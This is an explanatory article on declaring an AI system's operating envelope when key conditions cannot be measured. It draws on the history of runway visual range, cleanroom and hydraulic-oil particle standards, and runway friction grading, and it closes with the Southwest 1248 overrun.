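# Declaring an AI system's operating envelope when its key conditions cannot be measured

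## What is an operating envelope, and when does a condition have no metric?

An operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a developer claims that a system reaches a stated level of performance. A condition is any feature of the surroundings, input, task or users that affects how well the system works. For example, rain is a condition for a driving system, and the language of a question is a condition for a chatbot. Engineers declare envelopes because almost no system works under all conditions, and buyers, regulators and accident investigators need to know which conditions the developer's claim covers.

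The declared limit is the value, grade or description at which the promise stops. Some limits are numbers that anyone with the right instrument can check, but many limits that developers put on AI systems are phrases such as "in good visibility" or "for routine requests". Conditions like these often have no metric, meaning no agreed definition and procedure by which different people would assign them the same value, within a known error.

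### From the flight envelope to the operational design domain

The model case is the flight envelope in aviation, which states, at a minimum, the combinations of altitude and Mach number (true airspeed divided by the local speed of sound) at which an aircraft type must work properly. On a chart of altitude against Mach number, these combinations form a closed shape, and flying outside it is usually dangerous. Instruments measure both quantities, so a pilot, a manufacturer and an inspector will agree about whether a given point lies inside the shape.

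Carmakers instead use the term operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a widely adopted vocabulary for driving automation, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system or feature is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on place, time of day and environment, and the presence or absence of particular road or traffic characteristics. Each feature has exactly one ODD, which may contain many variables, and the feature works as designed only when every variable is within its limits. Some of the standard's examples would be much easier for an outsider to check than others. One vehicle drives only on a certain military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another feature works on motorways "under fair weather conditions", which the standard does not define.

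Aviation has since borrowed the term "ODD" and changed its meaning. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, uses "operational domain" for the conditions under which a whole AI-based system should work, and "ODD" for the conditions of the AI/ML constituent, the bundle of hardware and software that contains the trained model. It separates the two because a description of the whole system's surroundings is too coarse to guide the choice of training data. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the carmakers' ODD is therefore close to EASA's operational domain. "Operational domain" also has a different meaning for road vehicles. FAME's *Operational domain (OD)* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, takes the term from the standard ISO 34503, where it means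 a set of operating conditions that can describe a real place or an artificial test. The general term "operating envelope" avoids these conflicting meanings.

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, illustrate the aviation version with an invented takeoff function. They start from the flight envelope of the whole aircraft and select the takeoff portion for the AI/ML constituent, which covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so the designers must either exclude them or raise the limit to, say, Mach 0.5. The engineers also have too little takeoff data from below sea level to train a model, so the model's own ODD begins at 0 feet. Because every limit is a number, a reviewer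 can ask what happens in a specific range, such as Mach 0.4 to 0.5, which would not be possible with a condition like "fairly fair weather".

### The three parts of a scope claim

A scope claim names a system, a set of conditions and a level of performance. Engineers have long made claims in this form. Following a 1996 aerospace guideline, EASA defines reliability as the probability that an item performs a required function under specified conditions, without failure, for a specified time.

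*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) treats an operational design domain (ODD) as a set of pairs (*u*, *c*), where *c* is the system's context and *u* is the usefulness it delivers there. A pair belongs to the ODD if it satisfies the requirements and constraints the system was built to meet. In the paper's example, a small network of battery-powered sensors sends packets of data by radio, and the context is radio interference in decibels. The design supports 10 packets per second at the worst interference it covers, −30 dB on the paper's scale, and up to 30 packets per second between −10 dB and 0. Anyone with an interference meter and a packet counter could test this. The example also specifies how performance varies within the ODD. Sending five packets per second at −28 dB requires full power, and the batteries last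 one to three years, while at −5 dB the lowest power setting is enough and they last five to eight years.

Suppose a developer claims that a system succeeds in at least 99% of cases "in good visibility" but doesn't define good visibility. A tester runs 1,000 cases and records 30 failures. If the tester counts every case as good visibility, the success rate is 97% and the claim is false. If the developer replies that visibility was poor in 25 of the failed cases, excluding them leaves 970 successes out of 975, or 99.5%, and the claim is true. They agree on which cases failed but not on which cases count, and they can't settle that disagreement from the claim. This can happen even when both are honest, because a failure is itself a tempting reason to think that visibility must have been bad.

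Weyns and Andersson argue that all software has an ODD because of how its makers designed it, whether or not anybody writes it down. Leaving the conditions unstated therefore doesn't remove the boundary, and users then find it by crossing it.

In a discussion paper for a 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that an AI-based system does its job safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". According to Stefani (2026), EASA's guidance requires applicants to show that an operational design domain (ODD) is complete, but the ODD is often just a list, and engineers lack a practical way to show that their tests have covered it. The industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, is still a draft. The responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

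### Four ways to lack a metric

People say that a condition "cannot be measured" in four quite different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some conditions have no metric because nobody has defined them. If a landlord advertises for a "quiet tenant", a cheap sound meter can measure noise, but the landlord hasn't said whether "quiet" means staying below a certain number of decibels, being silent after ten at night or not playing the piano. "Fair weather" in a driving system's ODD is undefined in the same way.

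**No instrument detects the condition.** The strength of an old climbing rope has an exact definition, the force at which the rope breaks, but the climber has no instrument that can measure this force without breaking the rope.

**Instruments disagree.** Two bathroom scales that estimate body fat can show noticeably different percentages for the same person on the same morning. Each manufacturer uses its own formula to infer fat from a weak electric current, so "under 20% body fat" means something different on each scale.

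**The number does not predict performance.** A runner copes far better with 30 °C on a dry day than on a humid one, so even an accurate temperature reading is not enough to predict how a run will go.

This last defect is the hardest to notice because everything appears to be measured. Kaakai and colleagues give an aeronautical example. Their takeoff envelope has two variables, altitude and Mach number, and leaves out air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. A model trained on data from different temperatures can therefore receive a correct altitude and Mach number, both inside the declared range, and still respond wrongly. In their example, the model receives an input of Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet but gives the response that would be correct for Mach 0.225.

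A condition can have several of these defects at once, and the order in which they are fixed matters. Better sensors help only after someone has defined the condition, and a careful definition alone does not provide a way to measure it.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Suppose an airline refuses suitcases over 23 kilograms. The rule works because it rests on an **operational definition**, which defines a property by the steps used to measure it. The clerk puts the closed case on the desk scale, waits for the display to settle and reads the number, and the case counts as "heavy" if that number is over 23. This way, the passenger and the clerk get the same answer. But operational definitions usually leave something out. Here, the rule allows a light but awkward case that can hurt a baggage handler's back.

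Weight is measured on a **ratio scale**, which has a true zero and equal steps, so a 20-kilogram case is twice as heavy as a 10-kilogram one. Mach number is also measured on a ratio scale. An **ordinal scale** gives only an order. For example, a sauce marked hot is hotter than one marked medium, but we can't tell from the labels whether it is twice as hot, or whether the step from mild to medium equals the step from medium to hot. A grade is a category on an ordinal scale that people assign by following a written description. A limit set in grades can still be checked, provided that different people following the description give the same case the same grade.

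Numbering a set of categories does not show what kind of scale they form. J3016 numbers its levels of driving automation from 0 to 5 but describes them as "nominal, rather than ordinal". The numbers label how work is divided between driver and system. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and there can be no Level 2.5. The levels are also "assigned, rather than measured". SAE International considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests to verify a feature's level, so the level records what the manufacturer intended.

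A **proxy** is something observable used in place of a condition that nobody can measure directly. Fairgrounds admit children to a ride by height, although the operator cares about whether the restraint will hold the child and whether the child will sit still. Height is quick to check and a rough guide to both. It fails for a tall six-year-old who won't sit still. With a good proxy, people have some idea how often such failures happen.

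**Traceability** is the chain of comparisons that connects a reading to an accepted standard. A technician checks the desk scale against reference weights, a laboratory has compared those weights with better ones, and the chain ends at the definition of the kilogram. Without it, a passenger whose case passed at home and failed at the airport could fairly ask why the airport's scale should win. (EASA's concept paper uses the same word for something else, the ability to follow a piece of data through sampling, labelling and processing.)

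**Measurement uncertainty** is the range within which the true value plausibly lies. If the check-in scale is accurate to within 0.2 kilograms, a reading of 23.1 means the suitcase weighs between 22.9 and 23.3, so it could be over or under the 23-kilogram limit. Every declared limit has a band like this around it, and a careful declaration states whether the user or the maker gets the benefit of the doubt inside the band.

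### Measuring in a test and observing in use

Testers can set or measure many conditions of an AI system with equipment that the finished product does not carry, much as a laboratory can measure the force that breaks a sample of climbing rope but a climber halfway up a wall cannot. During use, the user or a runtime monitor must determine whether the system is still within its declared limits. A runtime monitor is a component built for this purpose, and it can use only the system's inputs and outputs.

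One example in J3016 is a motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature continues by using a digital map, other sensors and the vehicle ahead. If they fade for longer, it prompts the human to take over. The standard gives no distance or time that separates the two cases, and leaves the driving system to determine when a change in conditions calls for a fallback.

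The forgotten air temperature is worse, because a monitor may have nothing to check. Kaakai and colleagues observe that if the system could detect such cases while running, its designers would already have included the relevant feature in the ODD. Sometimes an output outside its permitted range reveals the error. A faulty input can also hide that the system is outside its envelope. In another of their examples, an aircraft at 20,000 feet is well outside the takeoff envelope, but a scaling error changes the altitude input to 2,000 feet and the model treats it as normal. They suggest cross-checking the input against an independent source of the same information.

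A condition can also be easy to observe in use but missing from the test and training data. An altimeter can show that an aircraft is 500 feet below sea level, but the engineers in the takeoff example lacked test and training data from such places, so they set the lower limit of the model's ODD at 0 feet.

### What a car supplier's engineers reported in 2022

*Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of the car industry, found several of these problems in everyday engineering work. The study is dated, since it predates the publication of ISO 34503 in 2023, but it documents what happens when a team has to build to conditions that nobody has defined precisely. The researchers interviewed 13 people, for about an hour each, on how they defined the context of machine-learning functions for automated driving. Seven worked for two supplier companies and four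 for carmakers. The other two came from a research company and the Swedish Transport Administration.

All 13 interviewees accepted the SAE definition of an operational design domain (ODD), and all complained that it had no standard format. One described deriving the ODD from the product's intended uses, while another started with an ODD and selected uses that fitted it. Conditions without numbers caused particular trouble. Engineers could not compare descriptions of a context because it was unclear what phrases like "in good weather conditions" meant. Assumptions about the context often went unrecorded, so later developers could mistake them for facts. The interviewees also knew of no good practice for determining whether a system was still operating within its intended context.

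The study interviewed only thirteen people from one industry, so it cannot show how common these problems were. The check on its findings was also limited to a vote among four of the interviewees. But the study does record that developers who did not know the right context began with an ODD that was too strict and widened it only in small steps, each after a new proof of safety. The interviewees blamed this for needlessly long development and testing, and for overly cautious systems.

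## How did visibility become a number that decides a landing?

"Good visibility" was once as vague in aviation as it still is in claims about driving systems. Airports now report the runway visual range (RVR), a distance in metres. If it is below the minimum for the runway, a pilot normally may not start a precision approach, in which radio signals guide the aircraft down towards the runway. The physics behind the number dates from 1924, but aviation authorities did not settle on the current definition until 1974. In between, they had to agree whose eyesight the number should represent, what that person would be looking for and where on the airfield to take the reading.

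### Landmarks, tents and flares

Weather observers used to judge visibility by landmarks. They knew the distances to a set of dark objects on the horizon and reported the distance to the farthest one they could still recognise. Visibility could vary with direction, so American stations reported the "prevailing visibility", the greatest distance an observer could see around at least half of the horizon.

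These reports often misled pilots, especially at night. *Visual Range* (Douglas, 1977), a technical history from the US National Bureau of Standards, explains that North American observers looked for lamps of moderate strength after dark, while most other countries reported how far away a black object would be visible in daylight. The second convention suited meteorologists because the number depended only on the condition of the air. But a pilot looks for runway lights, which at night are visible from roughly three times that distance. Douglas cites a British lighting engineer who said that pilots reacted with "incredulity mixed with resentment" when they learned what the figure meant.

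Observers were also in the wrong place. In 1949 the US Weather Bureau compared an observer on the terminal building at Washington National Airport with another about 3,000 feet away, near the end of the runway. Their averages were close, but sometimes their readings differed enough to affect a landing. The Berlin airlift had just shown how much bad reports could matter, because aircraft arrived so close together that a pilot who missed an approach had to return to base without a second try.

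British airports moved the observer to the runway. From autumn 1951, a member of Heathrow's fire and rescue service sat in a caravan near the end of the runway and counted markers. The markers were small tents, half black and half white, at 100-yard intervals by day, and flares by night. Engineers had spaced the flares so that if the observer saw, say, six, a pilot would see the runway lights from 600 yards. Pilots then complained much less. But the method assumed that the observer and the pilot had equally sensitive eyes, and nobody checked the observer's count. It also left the fire service two people short whenever there was fog, because one was counting and another was on the way to take over.

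### From lost light to a distance

American engineers had started on an instrument in 1940, when the Civil Aeronautics Administration asked the Bureau for a visibility meter. They built the transmissometer, a lamp of constant brightness with a light detector some distance away. Dividing the detector's reading by its reading in very clear air gives the fraction of light that passes through the air between them. Douglas and Young (1945), in *Development of a Transmissometer for Determining Visual Range*, describe a detector that sent out electrical pulses at a rate proportional to the light it received. They chose pulses because a long cable can weaken a current without changing the number of pulses.

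To convert the fraction of light into a distance, they used a formula that Koschmieder had published in 1924. Its derivation starts with a black object in front of a bright horizon. The object sends no light to the observer, but it looks greyer from farther away because the fog in between scatters daylight towards the observer's eye.

Let σ be the **extinction coefficient**, the fraction of light that the air removes per metre, and let *H* be the brightness of the horizon. A thin slice of air, *dx* metres thick, removes a fraction σ *dx* of the light already on its way to the eye. It also adds scattered daylight. The horizon itself looks equally bright through any amount of uniform fog, so for the horizon the gain must equal the loss, which means that each slice adds σ*H* *dx*. The brightness *L* of the black object therefore changes with the distance *x* from it as follows:

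*dL*/*dx* = σ(*H* − *L*)

Since *L* is zero at the object itself, the solution is *L* = *H*(1 − exp(−σ*x*)). The contrast between the object and the horizon is (*H* − *L*)/*H*, which is simply exp(−σ*x*). The object disappears at the distance *V* where this contrast has fallen to the smallest value the observer can use, the contrast threshold ε. Setting exp(−σ*V*) = ε gives **Koschmieder's formula**:

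*V* = ln(1/ε) / σ

Suppose that half the light survives a path of 75 metres, about the path length that American engineers later chose for runways used in the worst visibility. Then σ = ln 2 / 75 = 0.00924 per metre. For the same fog and the same instrument reading, the visual range is 3.00 / 0.00924 = 324 metres with a threshold of 5%, and 3.91 / 0.00924 = 423 metres with a threshold of 2%.

Koschmieder used 2%, a figure that came from laboratory work on vision, and Douglas found no sign that anyone had tested it in the field. The Bureau tested it on Nantucket in the summer of 1941. Observers looked at a row of black markers while the transmissometer ran beside them. The formula held by day, but with a threshold of 5.5%. The observers followed the weather service's instructions and counted a marker as visible only if they could make out its outline. Beyond the last marker that looked square,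 they could usually see one or two more as shapeless smudges, which they didn't count.

So the laboratory figure was right for an easier task, detecting something at a known spot. In later tests in the forests of northern Michigan, laboratory thresholds also held to within 25% when observers knew exactly where to look and had to give an answer. A weather observer has to recognise the marker, which takes more contrast.

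The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) defines **meteorological optical range** as the length of air that reduces a beam of light from a standard lamp to 5% of its original strength, which is roughly 3/σ. The definition doesn't mention an observer, but the choice of 5% is based on human vision, so a car's camera would need its own threshold.

Douglas and Young also worked out how an error in the light reading affects the calculated visual range. The relative error in visual range grows with the range and shrinks as the path gets longer. On a 75-metre path, a 1% error in the transmitted light changes the visual range by about 1.5% in the fog of the example, but by 12% to 15% when the visual range is 3 kilometres. A short path is therefore accurate in thick fog, when a landing is in doubt, and its larger errors occur in clear air, when the exact value hardly matters.

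### Lights need a different law

Pilots landing in fog look mainly for lamps, and a lamp fades in two ways. Its light spreads out with distance, and the fog removes part of it. **Allard's law** combines the two:

*E* = *I* exp(−σ*R*) / *R*²

Here *I* is the lamp's intensity in candelas (a candle gives about one), *R* is the distance in metres, and *E* is the light that reaches the eye, in lux. The lamp is visible as long as *E* exceeds the eye's threshold. Unlike Koschmieder's formula, this equation can't be rearranged to give the distance, so a computer or a printed table is needed to find the *R* at which *E* equals the threshold.

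The threshold depends on how bright the background is. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, lists four values in its guidance on calculating RVR, the *Manual of Runway Visual Range Observing and Reporting Practices* (2005). They range from 0.8 microlux (millionths of a lux) at night to 1,000 microlux in sunlit fog. The table applies three of them to a 10,000-candela lamp in the example's fog and also gives the results for a black object.

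| What the observer looks for | Threshold | Distance in the same fog |
|---|---|---|
| Black object, US transmissometers | 5.5% contrast | 314 m |
| Black object, WMO convention | 5% contrast | 324 m |
| Black object, Koschmieder's value | 2% contrast | 423 m |
| Runway lamp, sunlit fog | 1,000 microlux | 431 m |
| Runway lamp, normal day | 100 microlux | 607 m |
| Runway lamp, night | 0.8 microlux | 1,017 m |

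An automatic system calculates how far away lamps and black objects can be seen, and reports the greater of the two distances. Real systems also account for lamps being dimmer from some angles, so their figure for sunlit fog would be somewhat lower.

Dimming the lamps shortens the distance from which they can be seen, as a brighter background does. At a tenth of the intensity, the lamp would be visible on a normal day from 431 metres instead of 607. The reported value therefore depends on which lamp setting the calculation assumes. Under ICAO rules, reports for use at the airport normally assume the setting in use, while routine reports sent to other airports assume the brightest available. The *Federal Meteorological Handbook No.1* (2005) told American observers who reported RVR by hand to assume setting 5 "regardless of the light setting actually in use".

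Allard's law fit the Nantucket observations less well than Koschmieder's formula did. The lamps lit up the fog around them, and this glow made the lamps harder to pick out, so the observers' threshold rose as the fog thickened. Douglas and Young reported systematic deviations from the law at night. The Bureau fitted a curve to the observations and used that for night visibility instead.

### From a distance to a permission

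The United States began planning a switch from ordinary visibility to runway visual range (RVR) in the mid-1950s, starting with Newark. The current definition of RVR, which dates from a 1974 conference, is the range over which a pilot on the centre line of a runway can see its surface markings or its lights. Earlier definitions described the British counting procedure in increasing detail. Douglas remarks that the new wording settled whether RVR described what the observer could see or what the pilot could see.

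The landing categories gave RVR its role in deciding whether a pilot may land. Each category combines an RVR with a decision height, at which a pilot who cannot see lights or objects on the ground must climb away. The table compares the 1977 categories with the minima that ICAO's manual, as amended in 2018, describes as commonly acceptable.

| Category | Decision height (1977) | Lowest RVR (1977) | Commonly acceptable minimum RVR (2018) |
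|---|---|---|---|
| I | 60 m | about 800 m | 550 to 1,200 m, depending on the lights |
| II | 30 m | about 400 m | 350 m |
| IIIA | none | about 200 m | 300 m |
| IIIB | none | about 50 m | 100 m |
| IIIC | none | none | not listed |

The two RVR columns aren't strictly comparable, since the first gives the boundary of each category and the second gives working limits, but both make permission to land depend on RVR. In the example's fog, a Category I runway with the best lights, and so a minimum of 550 metres, would be open at night and on a normal day but closed once the sun came out above the fog.

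When a reading is close to the minimum, the rules mostly favour safety. According to ICAO, most countries round RVR down to the next step on the reporting scale, and all of them assume the lamps are weaker than new ones. At least one country lowers the reported value immediately when the fog thickens but waits for a clear improvement before raising it. ICAO warns against accumulating such margins, because too low a value closes a runway that pilots could have used safely.

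### What nobody measures

ICAO insists that RVR is an "assessment" rather than an instrument reading. Instruments measure the clarity of the air and the brightness of the background, and the lamp setting is known. The rest of the assessment assumes a standard pilot. The calculation ignores light lost in the windscreen, rain on the glass, the cockpit lighting, tiredness, and any bright lights that the pilot has just flown over. It assumes that the pilot's eyes are 5 metres above the runway, although the median cockpit window in the American commercial fleet of 1994 was at about 3.6 metres.

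Fog is also patchy. During one morning of tests at Arcata, a California airport known for its fog, two transmissometers on the airfield gave visibilities of 11,000 and 2,500 feet at the same moment. To deal with this, ICAO's method for testing new instruments excludes the minutes in which the reading changes quickly, typically 10% to 20% of the data in thick fog. This is a fair way to compare two instruments, but it means their tested accuracy applies to an operating envelope of uniform fog.

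The largest gap is between the view along the runway and the view from the air. A pilot on approach looks down at a slant, often through fog that gets thicker with height, and the distance visible along that line is the **slant visual range**. In 1953 and 1954, the Sperry Gyroscope Company flew 468 instrument approaches at two New York airports to compare weather reports with what pilots saw. Douglas reports that when there was low cloud, the official visibility exceeded the distance at which pilots first saw the start of the runway by an average of 2,100 feet in daytime and 5,400 feet at night. In fog that formed at ground level, the two distances were much closer on average, though they could still be far apart in individual cases.

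The aircraft's nose, rather than layers in the fog, caused part of what pilots noticed. It hides the ground directly ahead, and hides more of it from higher up. Douglas works through an example of uniform fog with a visual range of 1,400 feet in every direction. From a height of 200 feet, the pilot sees 627 feet of ground, enough for six or seven approach lights. From 260 feet, the pilot sees only 395 feet of ground and three lights. A pilot could easily mistake this change for a difference between slant and horizontal visibility.

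An international conference in 1954 asked for more research on measuring slant visual range, but this did not lead to a standard. ICAO accepts that slant visual range would be the ideal measure, but says it doesn't require it because it is inherently difficult to measure and there has been very little recent research. ICAO adds that runway visual range (RVR) is widely agreed to have kept low-visibility flying safe for decades. That safety record results from the whole system of radio guidance, lights, training and rules, so it can't show that RVR predicts the slant view well.

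In Categories I and II, runway visual range (RVR) determines whether the pilot may attempt the landing, but the pilot still checks the slant view directly by looking out of the window at the decision height. If the RVR overstates what the pilot can see from there, the usual result is a missed approach.

### Why the number could carry a rule

RVR needed an agreed observer, an instrument, a fixed place to measure and a rule that depended on the result. The observer, defined by the threshold at which the eye detects a light, had the weakest scientific basis. When American engineers needed thresholds for Newark, the values from test flights in fog differed by factors of hundreds or more, so an average would have meant little. They chose round figures by judgement, equal to about 0.8 microlux at night and 390 by day. That same year, the International Commission on Illumination independently recommended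 1 microlux at night and 300 on a dull day. The figures have remained in dispute, and Douglas thought the thresholds in ICAO's later guidance were "not appropriate", but an airport can still work with a disputed threshold as long as everyone knows which one it uses.

The number has stayed the same, but many airports now measure it with forward-scatter meters. As *Development and Calibration of the Forward Scatter Visibility Meter* explains, these calculate the extinction coefficient from the light that particles in the air scatter forward. They are less sensitive to dirty lenses than transmissometers, but they miss light that smoke or dust absorbs, and on some models the calibration for snow differs from that for fog by as much as 30%. ICAO therefore wants their calibration periodically traced back to a reference transmissometer.

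Written rules also specify where visibility is measured. The main reading represents the stretch where aircraft touch down, about 300 metres from the start of the runway. Technicians mount the instrument about 2.5 metres above the runway and no more than 120 metres to the side of its centre line. Category II operations need a second reading near the middle of the runway, and Category III operations normally need a third near the far end.

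There is some evidence that measuring visibility at the runway helped even before RVR. At Washington National Airport, pilots missed 63 of 983 approaches in bad weather during the year before controllers began to use runway readings, and 36 of 838 in the fifteen months afterwards. Douglas concedes that other causes may explain some or all of the improvement.

The first real test of the rule came in 1957, when the airlines complained that the RVR calibration was too cautious. They asked for new thresholds, which would have produced higher numbers in the same fog. A working group reviewed the evidence, found it contradictory and left the calibration unchanged. Someone at the meeting suggested that if the aim was to land in thicker fog, the authorities should lower the minimum openly. They later lowered it from 2,600 feet to 2,000, but only for airports with a specified set of approach and runway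 lights. Newark was the only airport that had them at the time.

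## How did contamination come to be counted or graded?

Engineers measure contamination in factory air or machine oil by counting particles. They also tried for more than fifty years to measure how slippery snow and ice make runways, but pilots could not reliably predict from any of these measurements how far their aircraft would roll. Airports now give each third of a runway a grade from 0 to 6, which an inspector looks up in a table.

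### Particles in a cleanroom

A cleanroom is a workspace with filtered air, used to make things that a speck of dust can ruin, such as computer chips and injectable medicines. The US government introduced Federal Standard 209 for these rooms in 1963, according to *Evolution of Cleanroom Standards*, a timeline by the instrument maker HORIBA. A room's class depended on the number of particles in a cubic foot of air. A Class 100 room could have at most 100 particles per cubic foot that were half a micrometre (half a thousandth of a millimetre) or more across.

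The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 14644-1, a metric replacement for Federal Standard 209, in 1999. *Federal Standard 209 Shelved, ISO Reigns* (DeSorbo, 2001) reports that an American professional society then asked the government to retire the older standard, because keeping "one cleanroom standard too many" could put the United States at an economic disadvantage. The government cancelled it in November 2001.

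Innovation.world's *ISO 14644-1 Cleanroom Classification Standard* gives the formula for the new classes:

*C* = 10^*N* × (0.1/*D*)^2.08

Here *N* is the class, from 1 for the cleanest rooms to 9, and *C* is the largest number of particles of *D* micrometres or more that a cubic metre of air may contain. For class 5 and particles of 0.5 micrometres, (0.1/0.5)^2.08 is 0.03517, and multiplying by 100,000 gives 3,517, which ISO rounds to 3,520. This is almost the same as the old Class 100 limit, about 3,530 per cubic metre, so owners could reclassify a room without rebuilding it. Vendors' glossaries such as Connect 2 Cleanrooms' *The Federal Standard 209E* still list the old and new classes side by side.

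Each step in class allows ten times as many particles. The exponent assumes a typical mixture of dust, in which the count falls by a factor of about 4.2 each time the minimum particle size doubles. A room with an unusual source of dust may pass at one size and fail at another, so a full statement of class includes the particle size. It also states whether the room was empty, equipped but idle, or in use, because people shed particles.

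ISO's method also accounts for chance variation in the count. The tester must sample enough air to catch at least 20 particles if the room is exactly at its limit, which for class 5 at 0.5 micrometres means 5.7 litres. A count of about 20 typically varies by four or five either way, so the tester knows roughly how large the error is.

The count is still a proxy for contamination. ISO warns that the count cannot describe the "physical, chemical, radiological, or viable nature" of the particles. A flake of skin carrying bacteria and a grain of sand of the same size each add one to the total, so a company that makes injections must also test for living organisms.

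### Hydraulic oil and a change of dust

Particles in hydraulic oil wear out pumps and jam valves. Machine makers set limits on them using a code from the standard ISO 4406, in which each number stands for a range of counts and each range is about double the one below it. For example, a millilitre of oil coded 18/16/13 contains 1,300 to 2,500 particles of at least 4 micrometres, 320 to 640 of at least 6, and 40 to 80 of at least 14.

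Technicians calibrate automatic particle counters with dust of known particle sizes. For decades they used AC Fine Test Dust, which an American car-parts maker produced for testing air filters. After production ended in the 1990s, ISO adopted another test dust and a new calibration traceable to the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

According to ISO (1999), particles that engineers had called 2, 5, 10 and 15 micrometres measured about 4.6, 6.4, 9.8 and 13.6 micrometres under the new calibration. The smallest size more than doubled while the largest shrank, so engineers could not correct old records by multiplying every size by the same factor.

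ISO moved its thresholds from 5 and 15 micrometres to 6 and 14, close to what the old sizes measure on the new scale, so the code numbers in existing maintenance rules kept roughly the same meaning. If it had kept 5 and 15, the same oil would have seemed to contain more small particles and fewer large ones. ISO also added a count at 4 micrometres. Sizes on the new scale are marked "(c)", which stands for "certified", according to Machinery Lubrication's *Standardized Test Dusts*. The same article warns that a filter material will give different performance curves when tested with the old and new dusts.

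Later a new batch of reference dust shifted the sizes again, by about 10%. ISO (2019) therefore describes two acceptable ways to report a size, µm(c) and µm(b). An engineer can convert between them only if the limit includes the letter.

### Good, fair, poor or nil

Snow on a runway affects how well an aircraft can brake and steer. Engineers describe braking with a coefficient, the braking force divided by the weight on the wheels. This coefficient is exactly defined, but it depends on the tyres and the anti-skid system as well as the snow, so nobody can determine it by looking at the runway.

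Pilots therefore relied on three substitutes. Airport staff reported the type and depth of whatever was on the runway, vehicles measured friction, and pilots who had just landed described the braking as "good", "fair", "poor" or "nil". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, describes all three in *Runway Overrun and Collision, Southwest Airlines Flight 1248* (2007).

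Pilots' reports came from actual landings, but the words had no agreed meaning. A pilot who expected ice might call the braking "good" where another would call it "fair". The report also depended on the type of aircraft and on how much of the slowing came from the engines' reverse thrust, which the pilot could easily mistake for good wheel braking. In 1982 the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to develop standard criteria for these reports. The FAA set up a task group, but after four years without evidence of progress the NTSB closed the request as "Unacceptable Action".

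### The search for a friction number

Friction testers that worked on different principles gave different results on the same surface, although the devices had seemed promising. International Airport Review's *ICAO*, a short history of the subject, quotes the report of a 1962 meeting at which one country announced a vehicle that measured the friction coefficient to within 0.01.

From 1972 to 1974, six countries compared their friction-measuring equipment in an ICAO programme. ICAO's *Runway Surface Condition Assessment, Measurement and Reporting* reports that the devices agreed to some degree, but that the agreement varied widely between pairs and with surface texture. ICAO had hoped that friction readings would track stopping distances closely enough for pilots to use them, but it describes the link to aircraft performance as "still an unsolved goal". The circular explains that a friction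 coefficient is "not a property of the pavement surface but a system response". A typical tester runs a small, lightly loaded wheel along the runway at the speed of a car, whereas an airliner's tyre is larger, has a much higher pressure and crosses the same snow at more than 100 knots.

In January 1996, NASA, Transport Canada and the FAA began a much larger effort, the Joint Winter Runway Friction Measurement Program. Thirty organisations from 12 countries took part. According to Yager (1999), a NASA engineer, the aim was to have all the ground devices report a single number that engineers could relate to aircraft stopping performance. International Airport Review's *Runway Friction Measurement Status* reports 40 weeks of testing with aircraft and ground vehicles. It also reports that water, ice or snow was a factor in more than 50 aircraft accidents between 1998 and 2006.

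The programme achieved the first half of its aim by producing the International Runway Friction Index, a procedure for converting readings from different testers to one scale. But when the NTSB reported in 2007, nobody had extended the index to aircraft braking, so there were no landing distances to go with it.

Canada had gone further on its own. For about 30 years its airports had measured friction with decelerometers, which record how quickly a braking vehicle slows down, and its regulator had published recommended landing distances based on tests with real aircraft. But even within one type of contamination, loose snow no more than 3 millimetres deep, the Canadian readings ranged from 0.16 to 0.76. ICAO's conversion table rated 0.25 or less "poor" and 0.40 or more "good", so an inspector who found a thin layer of loose snow could not rule out any grade on that scale.

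Friction testers remained useful for runway maintenance, the job engineers had designed them for. A 2010 study for EASA by Comfort, Rado and colleagues, *Runway Friction Characteristics Measurement and Aircraft Braking (RuFAB)*, distinguishes friction measurements that guide runway maintenance from those meant for aircraft operations. An airport that uses the same tester every month can see that rubber deposits are making its runway smoother, even if a pilot can't use the reading to work out where the aircraft will stop.

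### Southwest 1248

On the evening of 8 December 2005, Southwest Airlines Flight 1248, a Boeing 737, approached Chicago Midway Airport in a snowstorm. Only runway 31C had an approach that airliners could use in such low visibility. The reported runway visual range was 4,500 to 5,000 feet, above the 3,000-foot minimum for that approach. But the pilots would have an 8-knot tailwind and only 5,826 feet of usable runway, and their only information about how slippery it was came from other pilots' descriptions.

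A controller told the pilots that braking was fair except at the end, where it was poor. Another report, about three minutes before touchdown, was "good for the first half, poor for the second half". Under Southwest's manual, pilots had to go by the worst term in a report and could not land on a runway with poor braking if the tailwind exceeded 5 knots. Together, these rules required the crew to divert. But the pilots didn't know the rule about mixed reports, which the airline barely covered in training. They had agreed to divert only if braking was poor along the whole runway. Three other Southwest crews had just landed after similar reports.

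The pilots also used a cockpit laptop to calculate how much runway would be left after they stopped. The laptop couldn't accept a mixed report, so the first officer entered "fair" and "poor" separately. The table compares the two results with the investigation's later calculations.

| Braking | Source of the calculation | Runway left over |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Cockpit laptop | 560 ft |
| Poor | Cockpit laptop, assuming a 5-knot tailwind | 40 ft |
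| Poor | The same program with the 8-knot tailwind | −260 ft |
| Fair | Boeing's data | −260 ft |
| Poor | Boeing's data | −2,070 ft |

The laptop displayed the 8-knot tailwind that the first officer had entered, but for poor braking it used the airline's 5-knot limit in its calculation. With 8 knots, it would have shown a negative stopping margin in a red box. The calculation also already included reverse thrust, which the pilots thought would give them several hundred feet more. Even for "fair" braking with the same tailwind, Boeing's data and the airline's program gave answers 820 feet apart.

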